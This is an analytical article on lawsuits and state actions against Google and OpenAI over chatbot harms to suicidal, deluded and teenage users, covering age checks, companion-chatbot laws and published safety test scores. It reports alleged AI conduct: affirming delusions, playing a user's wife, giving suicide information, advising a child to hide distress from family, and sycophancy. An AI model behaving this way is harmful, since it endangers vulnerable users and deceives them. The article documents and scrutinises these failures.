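Google had rules against much of what Gemini allegedly did. In its policy guidelines for the Gemini app, Google says the chatbot should not encourage or enable dangerous activities, including suicide, and acknowledges that it will sometimes break the guidelines. So the dispute is more about how well Google tested and enforced its policy than about what the policy was.

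Google's published test results don't show how Gemini 2.5 Pro would respond to someone like Gavalas after six weeks. Google's technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models gives promoting suicide as an example of dangerous content that the models should not produce. But the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's equivalent of a system card, reports automated safety tests as changes from an earlier model and combines many kinds of harmful content into one figure. Readers can therefore tell whether the model broke Google's content rules more or less often than its predecessor, but the card has no separate scores for replies to suicidal or deluded users, long conversations, or emotional dependence.

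Google's rules for its most serious risks have a similar gap. On 22 September 2025, about a week before the airport trip, the company added "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for. The new category covers models that people could misuse to change others' beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. Gavalas's case involves one user, and no one has alleged that anyone misused the model to manipulate him.

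Google's privacy notice for the Gemini app has said that human reviewers read some chats to improve the service, after Google separates the chats from users' accounts. This helps protect privacy, but a reviewer who came across the plan for the airport might have been unable to tell whose it was. Google also says it may give information to a government agency when it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious injury. It has not published how staff would find such a case among Gemini chats, or how often they have found one.

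After the lawsuit, Google changed two of the safeguards at issue. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* reports that once a conversation triggers the new "Help is available" feature, the option to contact a professional stays visible until the conversation ends. Google also said it had trained Gemini not to agree with false beliefs and to separate a user's experience from objective fact. That training directly addresses the alleged failure, if it still works after weeks of conversation. But neither change alerts another person, and a user who believes the chatbot is his wife may not see why he needs help.

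### A 13-year-old's school laptop

A second Gemini suit involves a user who survived and whom Google had good reason to recognise as a child. The parents of the 13-year-old from North Carolina, whom the complaint calls Emma, sued Google in a California state court on 2 November 2026. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that the case has since moved to federal court.

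The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) reports that her school had blocked both the Gemini app and ChatGPT. But she could still reach Gemini through AI Mode, a chat feature inside Google Search, on the Chromebook her school required. Her lawyers allege that she started using it heavily in December 2025 and was exchanging thousands of messages a month by March. They say it convinced her that she had several severe psychological disorders, gave her information about suicide and advised her on hiding her distress from her family. At one point she asked the chatbot how to stop her "addiction" to it.

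Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) reports that the student began a document titled "Funeral" on 13 February and that the school's monitoring program, which was separate from Gemini, flagged it 32 days later, on 17 March. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), her lawyers' account of the case, reports that the alert went to a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier but was still on the list because the program was set up incorrectly. The counsellor warned the student's parents. Her mother, who was away, logged into the school account and watched her write a suicide note until her father reached her.

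If that account is right, better age estimation would have added little. Emma was using a school account, which is strong evidence that the user is a child, and the AI feature was available anyway. The lawyers also allege that Google lets adults with ordinary accounts download complete transcripts of their AI chats but withholds them for student accounts, so neither the school nor her parents could have checked Emma's chats.

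Google says it is taking the claims seriously and reviewing them, and that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to bypass them. Her lawyers reply that she was able to return to the subject repeatedly.

The plaintiffs also allege that Google's leaders knew that Gemini 3 Flash, the model released in December 2025, was dangerous and rushed its release. As evidence of the danger, they say KORA, a nonprofit research project, found that the model handled teenagers' mental health problems appropriately only 7% of the time. That figure comes from the plaintiffs' account, and it doesn't show what executives knew. But in January, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates products for children, tested the Gemini app for schools on 13 mental health topics and found related problems. The app missed signs of psychosis and mania, and sometimes presented symptoms as strengths, such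 as a "superpower". Emma's school had blocked that app, so the result is only indirect evidence about AI Mode.

One of Emma's claims relies on California's Companion Chatbot Law, which took effect in 2026 and requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. The law defines a companion chatbot by whether it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and it exempts some tools used only for purposes such as research or productivity. Google will presumably argue that a search feature is not a companion, but thousands of messages a month from one child would be good evidence against that.

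### Suits against Meta, xAI and Anthropic

News coverage so far shows no suit against Meta, xAI or Anthropic over a chatbot user's suicide, violence or delusions. AI Law Wiki lists a case against xAI, but it concerns sexual deepfakes of minors that its chatbot, Grok, allegedly generated. Some deaths have not led to a known suit. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man had a fatal fall while hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot persona that had told him it was real. The lack of suits may partly reflect better safeguards, but it is weak evidence of them. Anthropic's Claude has far fewer consumer users than ChatGPT, and many of them use it for coding, while people often use Meta's assistant for brief questions inside its messaging apps. A family also has to find the chats before it can sue, and lawyers tend to bring new cases against companies they are already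 suing.

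## State suits against OpenAI: safety claims and age checks

State attorneys general have also focused on OpenAI. Florida sued the company and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, and eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. Nair (2026) reports in *Oregon is suing OpenAI over teen safety* that Oregon has since sued too.

### What a state has to prove

Adam Raine's parents have to persuade a jury that ChatGPT helped cause their son's death. A state suing under consumer-protection law mainly has to show that OpenAI made claims about ChatGPT that were likely to mislead ordinary people, or that the company treated them unfairly. The states cite deaths as evidence that the claims were false, but their case can survive even if a jury doubts that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

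This approach also avoids two of OpenAI's better defences. The First Amendment gives misleading advertising little protection, and Section 230 doesn't cover advertisements OpenAI wrote itself, because it applies to information that other people provide.

States can ask for more than compensation. Florida's law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a court can order changes that affect every user in the state. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy group EPIC, reports that Florida wants to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting minors' data without notice and parental consent. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, by theinnovationattorney, explains that Florida can sue Altman personally because its law covers officers who directed or knowingly permitted deceptive practices.

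Attorneys general can also demand documents before they sue, while a family usually has to wait for discovery. According to the same newsletter, a coalition of states served a subpoena on OpenAI on 12 June. It isn't clear how much they obtained.

Kentucky had already sued Character.AI under consumer-protection law in January. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicted that other states would adapt Kentucky's claims to their own laws. In addition to its advertising claims, Florida accuses OpenAI of breaching a duty of care and creating a public nuisance. For those two claims, it will have to prove harm much as the families do.

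### Four safety claims that Florida disputes

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) bases only its allegations about the defendants' public statements on personal knowledge, and alleges everything else on information and belief. So there is little doubt about what OpenAI told the public, but Florida still has to prove that the statements were untrue.

Florida's complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT is "built with safety in mind", followed by the words "Not so", according to Mediaweek's *ChatGPT's day in court*. The lawyers also cite LinkedIn ads promising parents "always-on teen safety protections", as quoted in PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The table compares these and two other claims with Florida's allegations.

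| What OpenAI or Altman told the public | What Florida alleges |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT is "built with safety in mind" | It encouraged Adam Raine's suicide and helped people accused of murder |
| It has "always-on teen safety protections" | The free version has no age check, and parents get alerts only if they have linked accounts, and then only in "limited situations" |
| Its memory makes it "more helpful as you chat" | Memory was on by default, reinforced whatever users disclosed and simulated a personal bond |
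| GPT-5 is a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | AI chatbots make errors on about 45% of questions about world events |

OpenAI can argue that "built with safety in mind" and the line about PhD-level experts are sales talk, which courts usually tolerate when it is too vague to test. The 45% figure is also a poor test of the PhD-level claim, because it covers several companies' chatbots and concerns news, not scientific expertise. The claim about memory may well be true for most users. OpenAI has since changed the wording in its settings to "more relevant and personalized", which could be a quiet correction or a routine edit.

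OpenAI's promise of "always-on" protection is Florida's best target. The promise is specific and about safety, and OpenAI made it to parents. It is also true only when OpenAI recognises that a user is a teenager, because teenagers it mistakes for adults get the adult version.

But to prove that the newer promises were misleading, Florida needs evidence of how ChatGPT responded to teenagers after OpenAI made those promises. Adam Raine died in April 2025, months before OpenAI released parental controls, so his death can't show that a later advertisement mentioning those controls was false. Florida's lawyers also cite a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, whose researchers posed as teenagers and got ChatGPT to write suicide notes for an invented 13-year-old. That test has the same limitation because it dates from August 2025 or earlier.

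### The October suits

The eight states that sued in October make the same central charge. Bernard and Hendrix found that their complaints share lawyers and large identical passages, so they are closer to one investigation than eight. Courts in nine states, including Florida, now have many of the same claims before them and could rule on them differently.

Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said the states sued separately so that each could use its own consumer law. Nebraska's Mike Hilgers wants parents from his state on the jury (Opsahl, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, 2026). He is suing under two general laws against deceptive practices and Nebraska's Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act (KVSH, *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT*, 2026).

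Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Arizona alleges ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with their parents. If so, parental alerts matter more, because the chatbot would be making parents less likely to learn of a problem any other way.

The states also complain about bad tax advice, damage to critical thinking and AI agents that commit computer crimes. Some want a court to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). These subjects are serious, but they make the cases less focused, because a judge can decide whether OpenAI misled parents about teen protections without deciding how anyone should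 build self-improving AI.

OpenAI says it wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". That is a reasonable objection to making AI policy through lawsuits. But Kris Kobach, the Kansas attorney general, made a good reply when he said that Congress had more than 150 bills before it and most had not received a committee vote.

The states have reason for optimism because in August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram, ending a trial. The settlement shows how much pressure such suits can put on a company, though it is not a finding against Meta, let alone OpenAI.

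### OpenAI's response

OpenAI told reporters that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report credited to the newsletter Platformer. The company pointed to its parental controls and break reminders. In August it had also introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter safeguards.

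OpenAI told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity, and that they spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. These figures are a good argument against banning teenagers altogether, but much weaker evidence that vulnerable teenagers are safe. A student can use ChatGPT for homework and still confide in it at night, and a low average can hide a few very heavy users. OpenAI can calculate these figures only from the accounts it believes belong to teenagers.

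Bird quoted a recent interview in which Altman said the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Almost every useful technology does some harm, so this view is less shocking than she suggests, but it fits poorly with advertising that reassures parents.

### Florida's criminal investigation

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026, before the state filed its civil suit. The investigation concerns a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and injured six. According to ABC 17 News, it is the first criminal investigation of the company and is meant to determine whether OpenAI "bears criminal responsibility".

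In its civil complaint, the state alleges that the accused student, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT how many people he would have to kill to become notorious. It also alleges that ChatGPT explained how to operate his handgun minutes before the shooting. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in federal court in May.

A criminal case would be far harder to win than either civil suit. Prosecutors would have to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt, and a person is ordinarily guilty of helping with a crime only if they intended it to take place. The law doesn't recognise a chatbot as having intentions, so prosecutors would have to show that people at OpenAI had the required intent. They do not appear to have charged the company.

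Uthmeier had reviewed the chat logs before he announced the investigation, whereas Suzanne Adams's estate says OpenAI refused to give it her killer's chats. A bereaved family may therefore learn more if a prosecutor investigates its case.

### ChatGPT's minimum age and app-store rating

OpenAI says that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and that users under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian. It has not described any sign-up step that confirms this permission, and a 14-year-old can agree to the terms without proving they have it.

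The states also object to the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, which Bernard and Hendrix list among the measures that allegedly created a façade of safety. Apple bases these ratings on a developer's answers to a questionnaire, so OpenAI is partly responsible for them. But the change from 12+ to 13+ probably resulted almost entirely from Apple's revision of its rating categories in 2025. Before that, Apple had no 13+ rating, so an app with a minimum age of 13 had to be rated either 12+ or 17+.

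The better argument is that parents who see a 13+ rating are likely to think the whole app suits a 13-year-old, while OpenAI's own system treats the adult version as unsuitable for anyone under 18. The rating is accurate only if the company can put teenagers in the right version.

### How OpenAI guesses a user's age

OpenAI announced a plan to predict users' ages in September 2025, three weeks after the Raines sued, and began rolling it out on consumer accounts in January 2026. It said the European Union would follow some weeks later because of regional requirements. The system guesses a user's age from account activity and the age the user gave, and an adult it restricts by mistake can appeal with a selfie or an identity document.

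Florida's lawyers wrote in June that the free version of ChatGPT had "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever". This overstates the case, because OpenAI's age-prediction system had been in use for more than four months. The lawyers may have meant people who use ChatGPT without logging in, who have no account history to analyse. OpenAI responded by citing its age-detection tools and default protections for unidentified users, according to Top Class Actions (2026).

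Florida has a stronger argument about younger children. It alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. As OpenAI has described it, the age-prediction system separates minors from adults but does not distinguish an 11-year-old from a 15-year-old. Even if the system correctly identified an 11-year-old as a minor, the child would get the teenage version of an app that OpenAI says is not for children that young.

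OpenAI does not appear to have published error rates. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. The current rate may be lower, but outsiders can't tell without a published figure.

A single error rate would not be enough anyway, because OpenAI can lower it by restricting more adults. Suppose the system scores each account on how likely its owner is to be a minor, and OpenAI restricts every account above a cut-off. The invented figures below are for a million accounts, of which 100,000 belong to minors.

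| Cut-off score | Minors missed | Adults wrongly restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30,000 | 9,000 |
| 50% | 12,000 | 45,000 |
| 20% | 4,000 | 180,000 |

Lowering the cut-off from 70% to 50% protects another 18,000 minors and restricts another 36,000 adults, or two adults for each minor. Lowering it further to 20% protects only 8,000 more minors and restricts 135,000 more adults, or about 17 adults for each minor. At 20%, almost two-thirds of the people in the under-18 version would be adults.

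It is reasonable to accept many mistakes about adults, because an adult whom OpenAI wrongly restricts loses access to some material and can appeal, while a 14-year-old whom the system takes for an adult may get replies meant for adults for months. OpenAI's policy of restricting users when it is unsure of their age follows the same logic. But the public doesn't know how unsure the system must be before it restricts someone, so the policy could match any row in the table.

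To make its error rates meaningful, OpenAI could publish how often it mistakes minors for adults and adults for minors at its current cut-off, with separate figures for 13- to 15-year-olds and for 16- and 17-year-olds. It would need a test group whose ages it knew from better evidence than a stated date of birth. It could not rely on adults who had appealed, because people who appeal probably differ from those who don't.

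### The privacy objection

Adults who have to prove their age give up some privacy. People ask ChatGPT about illnesses, debts and affairs, and many would not want a passport linked to those questions, even if another company does the checking. Stored documents can also leak. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users through an outside contractor, including photos sent in for age appeals.

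Selfies are less intrusive but less reliable. Software that estimates age from a face is typically off by a few years, so it can tell a 12-year-old from a 30-year-old far better than a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Some older teenagers may therefore avoid the restricted version, while young-looking adults may have to provide a document.

Predicting users' ages from their behaviour means most people don't have to submit documents, but the company has to analyse how everyone uses the service. That seems less intrusive than checking everyone's identity, because OpenAI already stores the conversations. It would be harder to defend if the company used the age estimates for advertising.

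The states accuse OpenAI of collecting too much data about children and of doing too little to find out who is a child. Both complaints can be fair, but fixing the second usually involves collecting more data, and the states have not fully addressed this conflict. A sensible court order would limit how long OpenAI keeps age data and what else it may use the data for.

### Which protections applied to Mathias Habib?

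The case of Mathias Habib, the 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, is a hard test of these safeguards because several of them already existed. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups representing his family, says he was near the top of his class and had no history of mental illness. It alleges that over three months ChatGPT, without his asking, turned their chats to philosophy and persuaded him that living meant suffering and that dying would set him free. The lawyers say a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death.

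Three months before late April takes the conversations back to about January, when OpenAI was starting to roll out age prediction. This is how the timing compares with the company's main protections for teenagers:

| Protection | Introduced | Could it have applied to him? |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls and alerts | September 2025 | Only if a parent had linked an account |
| Stricter rules for teenagers in the Model Spec | December 2025 | Only if OpenAI treated him as a minor |
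| Age prediction | From January 2026 | Probably, if it had reached accounts in Lebanon |
| Safety summaries | May 2026 | No, he had already died |
| ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | No, he had already died |

In their announcement, the lawyers do not give the age on his account or say whether a parent had linked to it. If he gave his real age, OpenAI had no need to predict it, and the case is about how the teenage version behaved. If he claimed to be an adult, his lawyers will want to know what score the age-prediction system gave him and how close it was to the cut-off. Software that estimates age from how people use ChatGPT could easily classify a bright boy who discusses ancient philosophy as an adult.

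A correct guess of his age might not have changed the early conversations. OpenAI's under-18 settings reduce exposure to content such as graphic violence and sexual role play, and a discussion of whether life is suffering contains neither. Many 15-year-olds read philosophers who are gloomy about life, and I would not want a chatbot to refuse to discuss them. The failure is much clearer from late March, when, according to the family, he told ChatGPT he was suicidal. From then on, his age should have affected both the replies and the decision about whom to alert.

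His father, Charbel, asks why a company should let a chatbot talk to children at all. He accepts that AI may help to cure cancer, but says none of that happens in a chat with a 15-year-old. Character.AI reached a similar conclusion when it ended open-ended chat for under-18s. Teenagers would lose more from a ban on ChatGPT, because so many of them use it for schoolwork. OpenAI could instead allow schoolwork but end long personal conversations, though it is often hard to tell whether a teenager is writing an essay about despair or describing their own.

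### The class action over children's data

On 13 October, the day before the eight states sued, a mother and her two children sued OpenAI in the federal district court that covers San Francisco. Their suit is a proposed class action, meaning they want to sue on behalf of many others with the same complaint. It concerns how OpenAI acquired children's data, so nobody in the class has to show that a conversation made a child ill or suicidal.

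Florida makes a related argument in its own suit, citing a federal rule under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). The rule requires companies to get parental consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. For a general service like ChatGPT, this requirement applies only if the company actually knows it is dealing with a child. Florida argues that OpenAI knows this because the press has reported widely on children's use of chatbots.

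That argument looks weak, because knowing that some users are under 13 is different from knowing that a particular user is. Florida also states that it is bringing no federal claims and cites the rule only as a standard of good conduct, which probably helps it keep the case in state court.

The knowledge requirement gives companies an incentive not to learn users' ages, since the less they know, the fewer duties they have. Age prediction could reduce that advantage if a court decided that a confident estimate counts as knowledge. Uncertainty about ages will also complicate the class action, because the two sides can't easily list the children in the class if OpenAI doesn't know who they are.

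### What California and New York now require

In most of these lawsuits, the plaintiffs ask a court to decide what a careful company would have done. Two state laws on companion chatbots now set part of that standard in advance. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's, SB 243, on 1 January 2026.

| | California (SB 243) | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Operators must have a protocol, publish its details and refer suicidal users to a crisis service | Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal users and refer them to a crisis service |
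| Telling users it is AI | When a reasonable person might think it was human | At the start of an interaction, up to once a day, and every three hours after that |
| Minors | Reminders at least every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexual content | No separate rules |
| Reporting | Yearly reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027 | None |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

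Neither law requires a company to alert anyone other than the user. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. That might have met much of the referral duty in both states without anyone around him learning of the danger. For California's reports, companies must count their crisis referrals, but 100 referrals to one teenager could look much the same as one referral to each of 100 people.

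The reminder that a chatbot is not human may also do little for users like Jonathan Gavalas, who allegedly believed he was married to an AI. A prompt to take a break seems more useful for a lonely 13-year-old who has lost track of time.

California's rules for minors apply when the operator "knows" that the user is a minor, which creates the same problem as COPPA. The law does not require age checks, so a company that never asks users their age could argue that it knows of no minors, although it would then be in a poor position to defend a negligence suit. OpenAI may also argue, as Google may about AI Mode, that its product is not a companion chatbot.

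Washington and Oregon passed their own companion-chatbot laws in 2026, both due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress does not appear to have passed one. A bill to ban AI companions for minors has been in the Senate since October 2025. Bloomberg Government reports that 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress in November 2025 to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws.

A less noticed California law, AB 1043, may do more about age. From January 2027 it requires companies such as Apple and Google to ask for a user's age when someone sets up a device, and to pass an age bracket to apps that request it. The brackets separate children under 13 from older teenagers, which ChatGPT's own system apparently does not do. The law also treats an app developer that receives the bracket as knowing the user's age range, so OpenAI could no longer claim not to know the age range of those users. The bracket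 is still accurate only if the person setting up the device tells the truth, but for a young child that person is often a parent.

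## What tests show about safeguards since the lawsuits

Companies have replaced most of the models involved in these lawsuits, so the chat logs can't show how a chatbot would respond today to someone like Adam Raine or Jonathan Gavalas. Tests can partly answer that question. OpenAI now publishes far more test results than it did when the Raines sued, and outside researchers have begun running their own long simulated conversations.

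### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of a crisis and reported how the update had changed ChatGPT's replies. In this table, a "poor" reply is one that did not fully meet OpenAI's standards.

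| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Good replies in automated tests, August version | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Good replies in automated tests, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Drop in poor replies compared with GPT-4o, as graded by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Estimated drop in poor replies in live use | 65% | 65% | 80% |

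OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than one billion weekly users. If these small shares had not changed by then, about 700,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.5 million would have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

OpenAI warns that its estimates could change materially, because rare events are hard to count. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the users who are planning suicide and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. Among a million users, 1,500 of them planning suicide, it would flag 1,350 correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. A company that counted flags would put the share of users planning suicide at 0.23% instead of 0.15%, and more than 40% of the flagged accounts its reviewers received would be false alarms.

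More than 170 clinicians helped with the update by writing ideal replies, rating the models' replies or advising OpenAI. For the comparison with GPT-4o, psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 replies to serious mental health situations.

The clinicians' results are less impressive than the automated ones. In the automated test on psychosis and mania, poor replies fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%, while the clinicians found only 39% fewer poor replies than with GPT-4o. The automated test used the August version of GPT-5 as its baseline rather than GPT-4o, but that can't easily explain the gap. The August version would have to be several times worse than GPT-4o, and OpenAI had said that month that GPT-5 was better in mental health emergencies. More likely, the clinicians objected to replies that the automated grader passed, or the automated test used conversations that the August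 version handled especially badly.

OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases so that the scores would leave room for improvement. The remaining 8% is therefore not the failure rate an ordinary user would see. But if testers pick conversations because the old model failed on them, a new model will probably score better even if its failures have only shifted to other conversations.

OpenAI also defined what counted as a good reply. Outside experts reviewed the definition, but the company trained the model towards its own standards and then scored it against them, so the result can't show whether those standards are right. It is still useful for showing how well the model follows them, since several of the replies quoted in the Raine case broke rules OpenAI already had.

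Clinicians don't fully agree on that either. OpenAI reports that they reached the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time, whereas two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reports little agreement on what developers should do when a user mentions self-harm, and says users can easily ignore a crisis line number or a suggestion to take a break. With that much disagreement, a difference between 91% and 97% means little.

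OpenAI also tested the weakness in long conversations that it had conceded in August 2025. It estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. The chart it published covers users who ask for self-harm instructions, which is the easiest danger to recognise. But Zane Shamblin's parents complain mainly that ChatGPT affirmed his decision for hours.

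### How the scores changed in 2026

After October 2025 OpenAI made mental health and emotional reliance part of its routine testing, and its system card for GPT-5.1 includes scores for both. The "mental health" score covers delusions, psychosis and mania. According to the GPT-5.2 card, the version of GPT-5.1 that answers quickly scored 88% on mental health, while the "thinking" version, which reasons before it answers, scored 68%. In GPT-5.2 those scores rose to 99.5% and 91.5%. The 20-point gap between the two versions of GPT-5.1 is a good reason to doubt any general claim that "ChatGPT" is safe or unsafe. It also supports the argument that experts in the coordinated cases need the exact version each person used.

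The 2026 cards added a better multi-turn test. In the older kind, the model replied once to a fixed conversation. In the new kind, a simulated user responds to whatever the chatbot writes and tries to draw it into an unsafe reply, so a small early mistake can lead to a worse one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, gives the share of the chatbot's messages that stayed within OpenAI's safety policies:

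| | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.4% | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 81.6% | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

Readers can compare all four columns with one another because they come from the same test, but not with the October 2025 figure of 91% for self-harm, which came from a different test.

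The self-harm scores improved a great deal during the first half of the year and then got worse. Between June and August, the share of unsafe messages rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI acknowledged that the increase was statistically significant but released the model anyway. It said that undesirable replies had not increased in its trials with real users and that it would investigate why the results differed.

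That decision resembles one from April 2025, when OpenAI trusted a favourable trial over its testers' unease and released a sycophantic model. The August decision is easier to defend because OpenAI says it checked the trial for harmful replies, whereas in 2025 it mostly looked at whether people liked the new version. But OpenAI did not give the size of the trial. If about 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a week, a trial of 100,000 people would include only about 150 such users, too few to rule out a modest increase in rare mistakes. I would have wanted an explanation for the results with simulated users before the release, though those users may have been more manipulative than real ones.

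The score is also calculated per message rather than per conversation. A self-harm score of 90% could mean that almost every long conversation contains a bad reply or two, or that one conversation in ten goes badly wrong from beginning to end. The difference would matter to a user in danger and to a lawyer.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra, its strongest model at the time, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed no significant change from their predecessors, so they had probably not reversed the summer's declines. OpenAI kept these multi-turn tests in its October cards, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

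The Astra card also describes a test that is closer to the situations in the lawsuits. It uses conversations about self-harm or violence in which the danger is clear only from the conversation as a whole. OpenAI runs the test with and without the notes about earlier signs of danger that it introduced in May 2026, and it reports significant gains for Astra. A test like this might have caught the alleged failures when Adam Raine gave an innocent explanation for a dangerous question and in Mathias Habib's philosophical conversations.

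The August card was the first to include separate scores for teenagers. GPT-5.6 Sol replied safely to 98.7% of difficult prompts about self-harm, but only 80.8% of those about eating disorders and 86.5% of those about age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI reported these results separately from the multi-turn tests, so they are weak evidence of how ChatGPT would respond to a 15-year-old who talks to it for three months.

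### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, also publishes results from multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm. In *Protecting the well-being of our users*, from December 2025, it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of these tests, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1.

Anthropic's researchers also gave each model real conversations between people and older versions of Claude, and had it continue from the middle. This test is harder because a model tends to stay consistent with the earlier replies, as ChatGPT probably did with Allan Brooks. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 70% of the time, up from 36% for Opus 4.1, but still failed in the other 30% of cases.

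Anthropic continued testing for suicide risk in 2026. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of the appendix to its Claude Mythos Preview system card, the company now scores suicide and self-harm separately from disordered eating. The same summary reports that 97.84% of replies to single harmful requests were harmless, but that figure combines many subjects and doesn't specifically measure replies to suicidal users.

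Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model Jonathan Gavalas used, had no separate score for how the model responded to suicidal users, delusions or emotional reliance. Independent researchers have since tested Google's newer models alongside competitors' models.

### What independent researchers found

The largest of these studies came out on 31 August 2026. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania in more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of AI models. The models were released between May 2024 and July 2026 by developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The researchers looked for 14 kinds of behaviour in the replies. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information on how people talk to their chatbots about mental health, which made the simulations more realistic.

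The study period begins in the month OpenAI launched GPT-4o, so it covers almost the whole history of these lawsuits. Transluce found that newer models respond significantly better to users in obvious crisis. This matches the companies' own figures but is much better evidence, because the same outsiders tested every model the same way.

They also found that models still sometimes struggle with less clear-cut cases, such as creative writing and role play about suicide. Two of the failures alleged in court are similar, one involving Adam Raine's fictional character and the other Gemini's role as Jonathan Gavalas's wife. This weakness is also the hardest to fix, because many novelists and students have good reasons to write about suicide, and a chatbot can't check whether a user's character is really fictional.

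The conversations averaged about 20 messages. That is a far better test than a single prompt, but Brooks talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours, and Emma, the 13-year-old with the school Chromebook, allegedly exchanged thousands of messages a month with Google's AI Mode.

Chatbots responded very poorly to users' delusions when researchers first tested them. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Au Yeung and colleagues tested eight models in 16 scripted conversations of 12 messages each, in which a user's delusion gradually deepened. The models tended to go along with the delusion, and suggested help only about a third of the times they should have. They did worse when the user only hinted at a dangerous plan. Those models are now old, and results from OpenAI and Transluce suggest that newer ones do better.

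Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, describes DistressBench, a more recent test by the data company Scale AI. In about 35% of the test conversations, leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google identified the distress but did not mention a resource such as a suicide hotline. The problem was worst in multi-turn conversations, where the models tended to offer sympathy instead. The headline is wrong because the 35% refers to conversations, not chatbots.

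A missing hotline number is a failure, but a model could do well on this measure by adding the number to every reply. The 100 or more referrals that OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine might have counted as a success by that measure.

### Tests that pose as teenagers

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates products for children, has tested several chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, as sources of emotional support for teenagers. Its report *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) found that they had improved at responding to explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm but could not safely handle the full range of mental health conditions, and it rated the overall risk "Unacceptable".

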